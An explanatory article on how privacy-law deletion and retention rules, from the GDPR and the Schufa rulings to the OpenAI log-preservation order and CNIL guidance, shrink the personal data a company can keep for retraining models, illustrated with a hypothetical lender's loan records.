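# How data-deletion rules limit the personal data companies can keep for retraining models

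## What happens to a training set when old records must be deleted?

Data-deletion rules in privacy law require companies to delete personal data after a certain time, when a person asks, or when a regulator orders it. The best known are in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the United Kingdom kept in its own version after leaving the EU. These rules matter to any company that runs a predictive model, a program that uses patterns in past records to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a card payment is fraudulent. Companies usually retrain these models, fitting them again on newer or more data to keep or improve their accuracy. Retraining uses stored records, and deletion rules shorten the history those records cover.

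A hypothetical lender makes 10,000 loans a month, and 3% of them end in default.

### From a log of events to a working model

The lender logs each loan as a row with the date, the amount, the borrower's income and debts, and whatever else it knows that day. Twelve months later, it checks the payment history and adds a column showing whether the borrower defaulted. That column is the label, and adding it turns the log into training data.

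*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), a paper on which credit models count as AI under EU law, describes how credit firms usually build their models. Modellers first fix an observation window, which supplies the inputs, and a performance window, in which they check whether the borrower defaults. Default commonly means a payment 90 days overdue. They then typically fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of default as σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of facts about the borrower, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Fitting means searching for the weights that best match the defaults in the training data.

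A model can perform well on the records it was trained on and fail on others, so modellers set aside some records, called the holdout set, and use them only for testing. For a lender, the most informative holdout set comes from a later period than the training data, because the model will be used on later loans. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) gives an example from Nykredit, a Danish mortgage lender, where the model predicts default within the next 12 months. The modelling data cover 129,789 borrowers between August 2017 and December 2019, and a separate test set covers 177,338 borrowers between January 2021 and December 2024. Testing a model on past periods whose outcomes the lender already knows is called backtesting.

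Models go stale because of drift, a change over time in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) distinguishes abrupt drift (a fraud pattern changes overnight), gradual drift (tastes change over weeks) and recurring drift (seasons, or weekdays and weekends). Dasari ran 3,933 experiments on synthetic data, network-intrusion records and loans from the US platform LendingClub. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, accuracy after the drift differed by 15 to 55 percentage points depending on the retraining policy. A simple linear model that updated itself after every example gained almost nothing from full retraining, but Dasari supplied each label immediately, so this result may not hold for a lender that waits a year for its labels.

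Each time the lender retrains its model, it must choose a training window, the past period whose records it will use. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) lists three ways to refresh a credit model: fit it on the old and new data together, fit it on the new data only, or load the current model and continue training from there. Under a deletion rule, the lender can't use the first option for months beyond the limit. The third option still carries over some of what the model learned from deleted months, because the current model was trained on them.

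### Which records the rules reach

Deletion rules apply to personal data, which the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines, in the same words as the EU original, as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A record without a name can still qualify, since location data or an online identifier may be enough to identify someone.

If the lender replaces each name with a code and locks the list that matches codes to names in a separate system, the data is pseudonymised. A thief who copies the file learns less, but the lender can still identify each borrower, so for the lender the records remain personal data. Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a company may keep identifiable data no longer than its purpose needs. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, states that this principle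 still applies to pseudonymised records.

Anonymised data are data from which no person can reasonably be identified. They fall outside most privacy laws, so the lender could keep them indefinitely. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, sets out the test in a consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The chance of identifying someone must be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. One check is whether any record contains a combination of values unique to one person. A record can fail this check even if each value is common. In the draft's example, many people on a street wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a suit is walking a dog. Data that fail the check may still be anonymous, but they need further analysis.

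Credit data do badly on this check. Scorecard projects often begin with hundreds of candidate variables per borrower, and a record with more attributes is more likely to be unique. The lender could also match an old row against its live accounts. The EDPB adds that the same file can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another, and that anonymous data can become personal again as identification techniques improve. In practice, the lender cannot anonymise an application when it arrives, because a year later it has to match that application with a payment history.

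The EU is still negotiating what counts as personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that data should not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026) that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

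### Deletion by age, by request and by order

Most records leave the training set because they reach a certain age. A company sets a retention period, which is how long it keeps a record before deleting or anonymising it. The ICO sets no fixed limits, but each company must justify its period by its purposes for the data and cannot keep data indefinitely "just in case". When the period ends, the company must remove the record from its backups as well as its live systems. Moving the record to offline storage does not count as deletion.

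Retention periods vary widely. UK credit reference agencies keep consumer credit data for six years. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) reports that Google adopted a default of deleting new users' web activity after 3 or 18 months. *Position* (2025) reports that, as of autumn 2025, periods for chat services ranged from 30 days for Anthropic users who opted out of training to five years for those who did not, with a default of 18 months for Google's Gemini. When records are deleted by age, a training set gains a month of new records each month and loses the oldest month, so the company can predict the loss.

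The right to erasure lets people have their data deleted, with some exceptions, and these deletions can fall anywhere in the training window. If one in a hundred of the lender's borrowers asked, a training set of 480,000 loans would lose 4,800. That loss is small, but the people who ask may differ from those who do not. Erasing a record also does not change any model already trained on it. Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen records from a model without fully retraining it. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, argued that the law might have to treat some models themselves as personal data, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct training records from them.

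An order is the rarest route to deletion and can remove the most, because it can cover models as well as the data used to build them. Lawyers call this remedy a model deletion order, or algorithmic disgorgement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the order covered algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from the illegally collected data. A 2021 settlement gave the photo-app company Everalbum ninety days to destroy the models it had developed with such data. In 2022, according to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, Weight Watchers had to delete data it had collected online from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent, along with any models built on them. *Beyond Algorithmic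 Disgorgement* traces how other enforcers and litigants adopted the remedy, but its future in the US is uncertain. In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported that FTC Commissioner Mark Meador had said such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures".

For a company that has broken no law, deletion rules usually shape the training set by removing old records, and it is easy to misjudge how much data is lost.

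### Why a 60% cut removes 75% of the labelled loans

Suppose the lender keeps each loan record for 60 months from the day it makes the loan. It then holds 600,000 records, but it cannot train on all of them because of label delay, the time between a prediction and the moment its true outcome is known, which is 12 months. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) describes the mechanism as a queue, which each record enters when the model makes its prediction and leaves for training when its label arrives. The lender's queue always holds the latest 12 months of loans, or 120,000 records. The other 48 months contain 480,000 labelled loans, including 14,400 defaults.

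If the lender shortens retention to 24 months, its store shrinks by 60%, from 600,000 records to 240,000. The number of loans awaiting an outcome stays at 120,000, because outcomes still take a year to be known. All 360,000 deleted records therefore come from the labelled loans, which fall by 75%, from 480,000 to 120,000. Only 3,600 of the remaining labelled loans are defaults.

| Retention period | Loans stored | Waiting for a label | Labelled loans | Labelled defaults | Labelled loans lost, against 60 months |
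|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 600,000 | 120,000 | 480,000 | 14,400 | none |
| 36 months | 360,000 | 120,000 | 240,000 | 7,200 | 50% |
| 24 months | 240,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 3,600 | 75% |
| 18 months | 180,000 | 120,000 | 60,000 | 1,800 | 87.5% |
| 12 months | 120,000 | 120,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

If retention falls from R₁ to R₂ months and the label delay is D, the lender loses a share (R₁ − R₂)/(R₁ − D) of its labelled data. This share rises with the delay. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the delay as 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. If retention fell from 60 months to 24, a fraud detector with a two-month delay would lose 62% of its labelled data, and a lender that waited 36 months for outcomes would lose all of it.

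Adding young loans to the training data early does not solve the problem. The lender can label a loan that defaults in its fourth month right away, but a loan that is up to date at that point may still default later. If the lender added early defaults immediately and waited to add the good loans, its training data would overstate the risk of default.

The table also assumes a start date for the retention period, and many companies count from a later one. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank keeps customer details while the account is open and may need to hold some of them for a set time afterwards. If the lender's 24 months began only when it learned the outcome, it would keep 24 labelled months, and cutting the period from 60 months to 24 would remove 60% of its labelled data.

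Deleting old records affects models more if they use past behaviour as an input. Nykredit's data include only borrowers with at least 12 months of loan history before the prediction date, and the label requires another 12 months of data after it. A lender that copied this design and deleted every payment record after 24 months would have just enough history for one prediction date.

With 24-month retention, everything the lender knows about default comes from loans made between one and two years ago. Newer loans can show a change in who is applying, but not yet whether similar people have become more likely to default. Solozobov tested this on 1.37 million LendingClub loans by changing only the relation between borrowers' characteristics and default, and four monitors that work without default outcomes showed exactly zero change.

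Training on fewer records doesn't necessarily make a model proportionally worse. *Online Algorithms with Limited Data Retention* (2024) studies algorithms that must delete each record a fixed number of rounds after it arrives. It shows that an algorithm that keeps records only briefly can match the error bound of one that keeps them permanently, provided the process generating the data stays the same.

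### Why companies want old records and lawmakers want them gone

Companies want old records partly because they provide more training examples, and the lender is particularly short of examples of default. Scorecard builders usually sort each variable into bands, and by convention every band holds at least 5% of the loans. With 480,000 labelled loans, the smallest permitted band contains 24,000 loans and, at the average default rate, 720 defaults. With 120,000 labelled loans, it contains 6,000 loans and 180 defaults, and a band of safe borrowers has even fewer defaults. A 24-month window may also not include a recession.

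Old records also make it possible to test new models. A lender that deleted its loan files after two years could not have assembled Nykredit's data set in 2026. If the invented lender tested a new model on a full year of loans, it would use all 12 months of its labelled data and have none left to fit the model on.

Lawmakers limit how long companies can keep personal data partly for security, since a breach cannot expose a file that a company no longer holds. A thief who broke into the hypothetical lender would find 600,000 loan files under the longer retention period and 240,000 under the shorter one. Lawmakers also want to limit surveillance. Veale and colleagues describe a trade in which distant data brokers collect personal records on a large scale and keep them indefinitely, in ways the people in them can hardly follow or control.

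The last concern is that old facts mislead. The ICO warns that data kept too long may become irrelevant or out of date, and that a company may then use them by mistake, to the detriment of everyone involved. A borrower who defaulted four years ago may have been out of work then and have a job now. Under the 24-month limit, the lender deletes 10,800 labelled defaults, all on loans it made more than two years ago.

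## Which rules require deletion, and after how long?

The lender's 24-month and 60-month limits are invented, and few laws set fixed limits like these. Under most deletion rules, the time allowed for deletion starts when the company no longer needs the data, a person asks for deletion, or a user stops using the service. Some rules then set a deadline, and others leave the company to choose one and justify it.

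| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, storage limitation | The company's purpose for the data ends | No fixed number; the company sets and justifies its own | Public-interest archives, research and statistics, with safeguards |
| GDPR, right to erasure | A person's request, on one of the listed grounds | One month, or three in difficult cases | Legal duties to keep the data, legal claims, free expression, public health, research |
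| California, general deletion right | A consumer's request | 45 days, or 90 with an extension | Security, legal duties, some internal uses, most financial data |
| California, data-broker platform | A request through the state's website | Brokers collect requests at least every 45 days and have 45 days to delete | Public government records |
| US rule on children's online data (COPPA Rule) | The purpose for the data ends | No fixed number, but the company must publish one | None that allows indefinite storage |
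| Illinois, biometric data | The purpose ends, or the person's last contact | At most three years after the last contact | Most financial institutions |
| India, large online platforms | The user's last contact | Three years, with 48 hours' notice | Account access, stored tokens, longer periods in other laws |

### When the purpose ends

The storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR sets no fixed retention period. The preamble adds that companies must keep the period to "the strict minimum" and set time limits for erasing or reviewing data, according to *The principle of retention limitation* by Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD.

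The German IT lawyer Thomas Helbing explains in *Storage Limitation (Article 5(1)(e) GDPR)* that a company must erase a record once it no longer needs it, without waiting for the person to ask. The need can end because the company has achieved its purpose, or earlier, because newer information has made the record irrelevant. The company must decide the retention period in advance, or at least the criteria for working it out, and tell people what it decided. Instead of examining every file, it can set a standard period for each category of data and review the categories regularly.

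The lender therefore needs a written schedule that sets a retention period for each use of a loan file, because the uses end at different times. It needs the file to collect repayments until the loan ends and to answer complaints for some time afterwards. It also wants the file for fitting the model that predicts defaults, if the law allows that use at all. The lender must be able to justify each period. If its own tests showed that loans older than 24 months added nothing to the model's accuracy, it would struggle to explain why it kept 60 months of them for modelling.

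The article allows longer storage for public-interest archives, scientific or historical research, and statistics. Helbing sees a tension in this exception, because it lets an organisation store data before anyone has planned a particular study, but requires the organisation to check whether anonymised data would be enough once a study begins. A company relying on the exception would presumably have to repeat that check for every new model.

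### How a court arrived at six months

In *SCHUFA Holding (Discharge from remaining debts)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide how long it was "necessary" to keep personal data. Schufa is a major German credit agency that sells assessments of people's credit to lenders and other businesses. German courts had released two people from their remaining debts after insolvency, one in December 2020 and the other in March 2021. Germany publishes such decisions in an online insolvency register and removes them after six months. Schufa copied them into its own database and kept them for three years.

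The industry's code of conduct, which the data protection regulator had approved, set a three-year storage period. UF and AB asked Schufa to delete the entries, and Schufa refused. They complained to the regulator in the state of Hesse, which found the storage lawful. They then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the legal questions to the EU Court.

Schufa relied on the GDPR's "legitimate interests" ground, which lets a company process data without consent if the company or a third party pursues a legitimate interest, the processing is strictly necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The Court accepted the interest because lenders need to assess borrowers and EU law requires them to do so before granting consumer credit. On the length of storage, the Court combined the other two conditions by asking whether a shorter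 period could reasonably serve the same interest. It added that the longer an agency stores such data, the greater the effect on the person and the stronger the agency's justification must be.

German law removes discharges from the public register after six months, so the legislature had decided that the debtor's rights then outweigh the public's interest in seeing them. A discharge is meant to let someone take part in economic life again, and a private copy that lenders still counted against the person would undermine that purpose. The Court therefore held that Schufa had no legal ground for keeping the entries beyond six months and had to delete them as soon as possible. The code of conduct did not change this, because a code cannot loosen the conditions in the GDPR. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether Schufa needed its own copy even during the first six months, when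 lenders could look in the register.

The permitted period for one type of entry fell from 36 months to six. Besides removing entries, the change can make a model's training data inconsistent. Suppose the invented lender buys credit reports and uses a past discharge as an input. Applications from before the change could show a discharge that was 30 months old, but later ones could show none older than six months. Two applicants with the same history could therefore look different in the training data depending on when they applied.

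### Later rulings on credit files

Other debtors soon argued that the same reasoning should cover ordinary unpaid bills. One missed the deadlines for three debts between 2019 and 2021 and settled them up to 21 months late, and Schufa kept telling companies that the risk of default was "very critical". heise's *Credit data storage* reports that the appeal court in Cologne awarded this person 500 euros. The court reasoned that Schufa should delete an entry once the debtor pays, as the public debtor register does.

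The German Federal Court of Justice overturned that decision on 18 December 2025. Schufa had received the data directly from the creditors, so keeping it longer did not bypass a public register's deletion period. The court also found that the periods in a revised code of conduct generally strike an appropriate balance. Under the code, an agency may keep a record of a settled default for three years after payment, or 18 months if the debtor paid within 100 days of the creditor's report and has no other reported defaults or entries in public registers. A debtor can still argue for a shorter period by showing special circumstances.

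Freshfields' *Federal Court of Justice strengthens credit risk management* (2026) calls this "a clear safe harbour" for three-year retention. That is a little generous to businesses, because the Federal Court sent the case back to Cologne to consider the debtor's special circumstances and, according to heise, did not fix the period itself. Other German courts have also arrived at three years. Five days after the ruling, the Nuremberg appeal court (OLG Nürnberg) announced in *Löschung von Einträgen bei einer Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025) that credit agencies may generally store settled defaults, and use them in scores, for up to three years.

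The Munich appeal court (OLG München) had looked at the statistical evidence a few months earlier in *Geltendmachung eines Anspruchs auf Löschung von Daten einer Wirtshaftsauskunftei* (2025). The debtor had owed 462.89 euros since October 2017 and settled the debt only in September 2023. He wanted the credit agency to delete the entry six months after payment. The agency answered with its own figures and a paper by the consultancy KPMG, which put the probability of a new default ten times higher when comparing three-year storage with six-month storage, and eight times higher when comparing it with two-year storage. A storage period can't change how people pay, so the figures probably describe how often people with an old settled default fail to pay again. However, the comparison group is unclear, and a party to the dispute supplied the figures.

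The court nevertheless accepted that a settled default still raises the risk significantly three years later, and it upheld the three-year period. Because the period started at payment, the agency could hold the record of a 2017 debt until September 2026, almost nine years after the debt arose. The court also noted that a deleted entry no longer counts toward the person's score.

All these cases concern what an agency may store and report about one person. A lender fitting a model instead uses old defaults as examples to estimate other people's risk, and the German judges did not rule on that use.

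### When someone asks

Article 17 of the GDPR lists the grounds on which a person can demand erasure, such as when the company no longer needs the data, when it relied on consent that the person has withdrawn, or when it processed the data unlawfully. Article 12(3) gives the company one month to act. It can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, as long as it tells the person within the first month.

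The "right to be forgotten" is narrower than its name suggests. A borrower usually cannot have a loan file erased while the loan is running, because the lender still needs it. If the lender relies on legitimate interests to process the data, the borrower can object on grounds relating to his or her particular situation. The lender must then stop processing the data unless it can demonstrate compelling reasons to continue. The Munich debtor objected, citing the difficulty of financing a car. The court said that a particular situation has to be atypical, and that he did not need protection more than others in a similar position.

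Even when a ground for erasure applies, a company can refuse under Article 17(3) to the extent that it needs the data for freedom of expression, public health, legal claims, or a duty under EU or national law. It can also refuse where erasure would seriously impair research or statistics, but few individual requests would do that.

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives consumers a general right to have a business delete information it collected from them. The business has 45 days to act and can extend this to 90. It may refuse where it needs the information for security, legal compliance, or certain internal uses that the consumer would reasonably expect. The right would hardly affect the lender's loan files, because the Act excludes data that fall under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal privacy law for financial companies.

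A second California law, the Delete Act, lets consumers send a single deletion request to all data brokers, which sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. The state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) for these requests on 1 January 2026 and describes the process in *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). A consumer enters details such as a name or a vehicle identification number, and the platform hashes them, turning them into codes that hide the originals. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to download the codes, match them to their own records, and delete what matches within 45 days.

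Brokers must check the platform at least every 45 days, so a request that arrives just after a check could take 90 days in all, the figure given in JD Supra's *California's Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*. If a broker cannot resolve a deletion request, it must at least stop selling the person's information. Brokers may keep information that the government makes public. They must also keep a small record of each deleted person on a suppression list so that they don't collect that person's information again.

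More than 300,000 Californians had signed up for DROP, the state's data deletion platform, by the start of August, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*. That is under 1% of the state's population, so most brokers' files probably remain nearly complete for now. The regulator planned to review what brokers did in the first 90 days, according to Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026), and that period ended in late October. A company that trains on data from brokers may stop receiving some people's data without ever getting a deletion request itself.

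### When the rule or the company's own policy sets a limit

The United States has no general federal counterpart to storage limitation, but its rule for children comes close. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule) covers websites and online services that collect personal information from children under 13. The current text, in eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*, allows an operator to keep a child's information only as long as is reasonably necessary for the specific purposes for which it was collected. The operator must then delete the information securely and may not keep it indefinitely.

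The amended rule also requires operators to publish a written retention policy in their online privacy notice, stating why they collect children's information, why they need to keep it, and when they will delete it. The amendments took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply, according to Fenwick's *What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices*. Bedoya (2025), then a member of the FTC, which enforces the rule, attributed the change to the agency's repeated lawsuits against companies that had apparently never deleted children's data. The best known of these cases concerned Amazon's Alexa recordings. A company that trains a speech recogniser on children's voices can still choose its own retention period, but it must now publish it.

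Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act limits how long companies can keep identifiers such as fingerprints, face scans and voiceprints. A company must destroy them once it has achieved the purpose for which it collected them, or within three years of the person's last interaction with it, whichever comes first. The Act exempts financial institutions covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, so it matters more to a company that trains speaker-recognition software than to the lender.

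India comes closest to a fixed time limit, though only for very large platforms. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, published in November 2025, set a three-year limit for online shops and social media companies with at least 20 million registered users in India and for gaming companies with at least 5 million. Under *Schedule III* of the rules, the three years run from the user's last contact with the company or the date the rules commence, whichever is later. The company must warn the user 48 hours before deleting the data, as Onmanorama (2025) reported, and a user who returns in that time keeps the account. According to the text on DPDP Wiki, the limit does not cover data needed to give users access to their accounts or to stored tokens they can exchange for money or goods.

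No platform will have to delete an inactive user's data under this limit before November 2028, because the three-year clock cannot start before the rules themselves. Taxmann's *India's DPDP Act and Rules 2025* describes a start in three stages, with the main duties taking effect 18 months after publication, which would be in May 2027. The same rules require companies to keep certain data and logs for at least a year and then erase them unless another law requires longer storage, a duty that Mathrubhumi's *Data protection rules notified* also describes.

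In India, a platform's three-year deletion period restarts whenever the user returns. The platform could therefore keep a regular customer's purchases from ten years ago under this rule, but must delete the whole history of someone who left three years ago.

### Duties to keep records

Other laws forbid deletion for a set period. Under the EU's anti-money-laundering directive, banks and lenders must keep copies of identity documents and records of transactions for five years after a customer relationship ends. British companies must generally keep their accounting records for six years from the end of the financial year. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements a law against discrimination in lending, requires creditors to keep consumer loan applications for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision. The EU's AI Act will add record-keeping duties for credit-scoring systems.

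If the invented lender operated in the United States, it could not legally delete its application files after 24 months. In the EU, the GDPR's exception for legal duties would let it keep records for longer, but only those that another law requires it to keep. The anti-money-laundering directive covers identity documents and payments. The lender might still have to delete other application details, such as the borrower's job or stated spending, after 24 months.

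Lawsuits can also create a duty to keep data, with much less warning. In the US, a company that expects to go to court must preserve relevant evidence, and a judge can penalise it if it doesn't. Such a duty conflicted with privacy law in the copyright case between The New York Times and OpenAI.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

The Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models, and other publishers joined. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which could contain copies of their articles, and objected that OpenAI was deleting some of the logs. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to order OpenAI to preserve all of them, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI defended the deletions by citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

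By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would set the deleted chats aside without an order. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied whether a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. On 26 June District Judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought the court could infer that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the chats left after normal deletion would have been a misleading sample.

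OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. The company explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the order covered its Free, Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions and most API customers. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never stored.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data lasted about four and a half months. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended it as of 26 September 2025, by agreement between the parties. OpenAI kept the logs it had already set aside, except those from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web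 domains that the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

The parties gave no reason for the regional exemption, but it covers the places where the GDPR and the similar British and Swiss laws apply. The order had put OpenAI in a difficult position there because the GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member-state law, not an order from a New York court. OpenAI might have relied on the separate exception for legal claims, but the agreement made this unnecessary for most European chats.

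In January 2026 Judge Stein upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that Wang had found sufficient: a sample much smaller than the tens of billions of existing logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting use of the material. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers asked for sanctions in July, accusing OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). At the start of November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government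 included, against New York Times* (2026).

### Why an archived record is not free for training

A legal duty to keep a record doesn't give a company permission to use it for other purposes. The EU's anti-money-laundering directive prohibits companies from processing the personal data they hold under it for other purposes, such as commercial ones. The GDPR has the same effect more generally, because it requires a purpose and a legal ground for each use of personal data. A tax law that requires a lender to store payment records, for example, doesn't justify fitting a model to them.

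OpenAI said it stored the preserved chats separately, let only a small, audited legal and security team see them, and could use them only to meet legal obligations. It also said the order did not change which users' chats it could train on. Users have little means of checking these assurances, but any company with an archive of this kind needs the separation they describe.

Suppose the invented lender operates in the EU and keeps loan files for modelling for 24 months. Anti-money-laundering rules require it to keep identity and payment records for at least five years. Its archive therefore still holds payment records for the 360,000 loans from the last five years whose files the modelling team has had to delete, including 10,800 that defaulted.

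An engineer with access to both the archive and the training software could restore much of the old training set in an afternoon. The lender therefore has to prevent the training software from reading the archive, limit who can open it, and record each time someone does. To train models on the older loans lawfully, the lender would need a separate purpose that covers training, and companies usually cite model improvement.

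## May a company keep personal data in order to improve its models?

In the EU, a company may keep personal data to improve a model if it states its purpose, including which model it means to improve, finds a legal ground for it, checks that training fits the purpose it collected the data for, shows that it needs each further month of storage, and sets an end date. The United States has no such general test, but its regulators have penalised a company that kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and gave better speech recognition as one of its reasons.

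### Stating a purpose

Under the GDPR, a company may collect personal data only for specified and explicit purposes. The French data protection regulator, CNIL, tells developers in *AI system development* (2026) that "the development and improvement of an AI system" is too broad a purpose, because the purpose has to limit which data a developer stores and uses. Almost any record might help some future system, so general improvement as a purpose excludes almost nothing. It also never ends, because a company can always improve a model further.

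CNIL holds that AI developers must still name a purpose in advance, although some object that they cannot because a trained model may turn out to have abilities nobody planned. It accepts that the requirement has to be adapted to AI. For a general-purpose system, the developer can state the type of system, such as a large language model, and the functions that are technically feasible. CNIL also recommends naming the riskiest foreseeable abilities and any functions the developer has excluded by design.

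A company that already knows what its system will do has less freedom to define the purpose of developing it, because according to CNIL that purpose is the system's intended use. The invented lender, which is in this position, could write that it keeps loan files "to re-estimate, once a year, the probability that a personal loan defaults within 12 months". Using the files to fit a model that picks customers for advertising would then be a new purpose, and the lender would have to go through the other steps again.

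A narrow purpose also lets a company test whether old data is useful for that purpose. A lender can test whether loans from four years ago help it predict default, but it can't test whether they help it "improve AI".

### Finding a legal ground

The GDPR offers six legal grounds for processing personal data, and CNIL thinks consent is often the best one when a company collects data directly from people who can refuse without losing anything. A loan applicant may not feel free to refuse a lender, and borrowers can withdraw consent later, which would leave gaps in the training set. The loan contract is a poor substitute for consent because the lender can pay out a loan and collect the repayments without training a model. CNIL accepts a contract as a ground for training only in exceptional cases.

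The remaining legal basis is usually legitimate interests, which the German credit agency Schufa relied on. The first condition, that the interest is legitimate, is easy to meet because CNIL accepts a commercial interest if it is lawful and the company defines it precisely. The second is that using personal data is necessary, which a company cannot show if anonymised data would be enough.

The third condition weighs the company's interest against the effect on people's privacy, taking into account what those people reasonably expect. CNIL tells companies to consider their relationship with the person, the context in which they collected the data, and whether the use serves only that person or improves the service for everyone. Borrowers surely expect a lender to consult their files during the loan, but fewer would expect it to train a model on those files four years after they repaid.

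A company can improve its position by adding safeguards. CNIL suggests anonymising data promptly, or pseudonymising it if that isn't possible. It also suggests letting people object, or have their data erased from a training set, without giving a reason. This goes further than the GDPR, under which a person who objects normally has to give reasons relating to their particular situation. By offering these options, the lender would give up a few records in order to keep the rest.

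### Fitting the new use to the old one

If the lender told applicants from the start that it would train models on their files, training is one of its original purposes. If it did not, and has neither their consent nor a law that permits the reuse, it must carry out what CNIL calls a compatibility test. The test covers the link between the original and new purposes, the context of collection, the type of data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and the safeguards.

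The invented lender would probably pass for its default model. It collected the files to judge whether people would repay, and it uses the model to make the same judgement about later applicants. Financial data are private but fall outside the GDPR's most protected categories, and the lender can remove names before training. Selling the same files to a company that builds a chatbot would be much harder to defend, because that use has little connection to the original purpose and borrowers would not expect it.

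Lawyers disagree about whether a new use that passes the compatibility test still needs its own legal ground. According to Recital 50 in the GDPR's preamble, the ground that covered collection is enough. But CNIL tells developers to identify a legal ground for improving a system and to inform people about it. A careful company would follow CNIL, since doing so takes little work and a regulator may ask for it.

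### Justifying each further month

A lender that has a legal ground for training a model on a loan file today must still justify keeping the file for five years. It has to show what the additional time contributes, which becomes harder as the period grows.

Suppose the lender refits its model once a year. Given the 12-month wait for labels, it can use each loan in one refit if it deletes files at 24 months, and in four if it deletes them at 60 months. To justify keeping files for 60 months, it must explain why it needs the same loan for three more refits.

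More training data alone is a weak reason to keep personal data longer. Extending retention from 24 to 25 months adds 10,000 labelled loans to 120,000, a gain of 8.3%. Extending it from 59 to 60 months also adds 10,000, but to 470,000, a gain of 2.1%. Each extension means storing another 10,000 people's files. In the Schufa case, the EU Court said that longer storage needs a stronger justification, but the argument from volume gets weaker as the period gets longer.

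The lender might make a stronger case by pointing to what the old files contain. If the only recession in its history fell in the oldest year, it could learn something from those loans that it could not learn from any number of recent ones. It would still have to ask whether it needs every loan from that year and every field in each file. CNIL wants developers to choose the technique that achieves a comparable result with the least personal data, and it warns against using deep learning by default. It recommends a small pilot study first, which can use synthetic or anonymised data.

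Finally, the lender sets an end date for keeping the data and tells borrowers what it is. CNIL's *Taking data protection into account in data collection and management* (2024) says the date applies to every copy, including the samples engineers extract to examine individual cases. It suggests using software that tracks when each record entered the dataset and deletes it automatically.

### CNIL's rule for data no longer in daily use

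CNIL's guidance also covers the period between rounds of training. Once a system's developers no longer need the data for their day-to-day work, the company should in principle delete them. It may instead keep them to maintain or improve the system, under somewhat different conditions for each purpose.

Maintenance means checking that a system still works properly. CNIL accepts longer storage for this where a drop in performance could seriously harm people, where product safety is at stake, or where auditors need the training data to measure bias. The company must first ask whether documentation or summary statistics would be enough. If not, it should keep only the relevant data, pseudonymise them where possible, and move them to separate storage that few people can access. The separation can be physical or logical, so a locked database on the same servers may qualify. This storage can last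 from a few months to several years if it carries little risk for the people whose data are kept.

CNIL lets the company use data from the same separate store to improve its models, but the company may take out only what it needs. It must have a legal ground for the reuse and tell people about it. It may not use each new development cycle as a reason to extend storage indefinitely.

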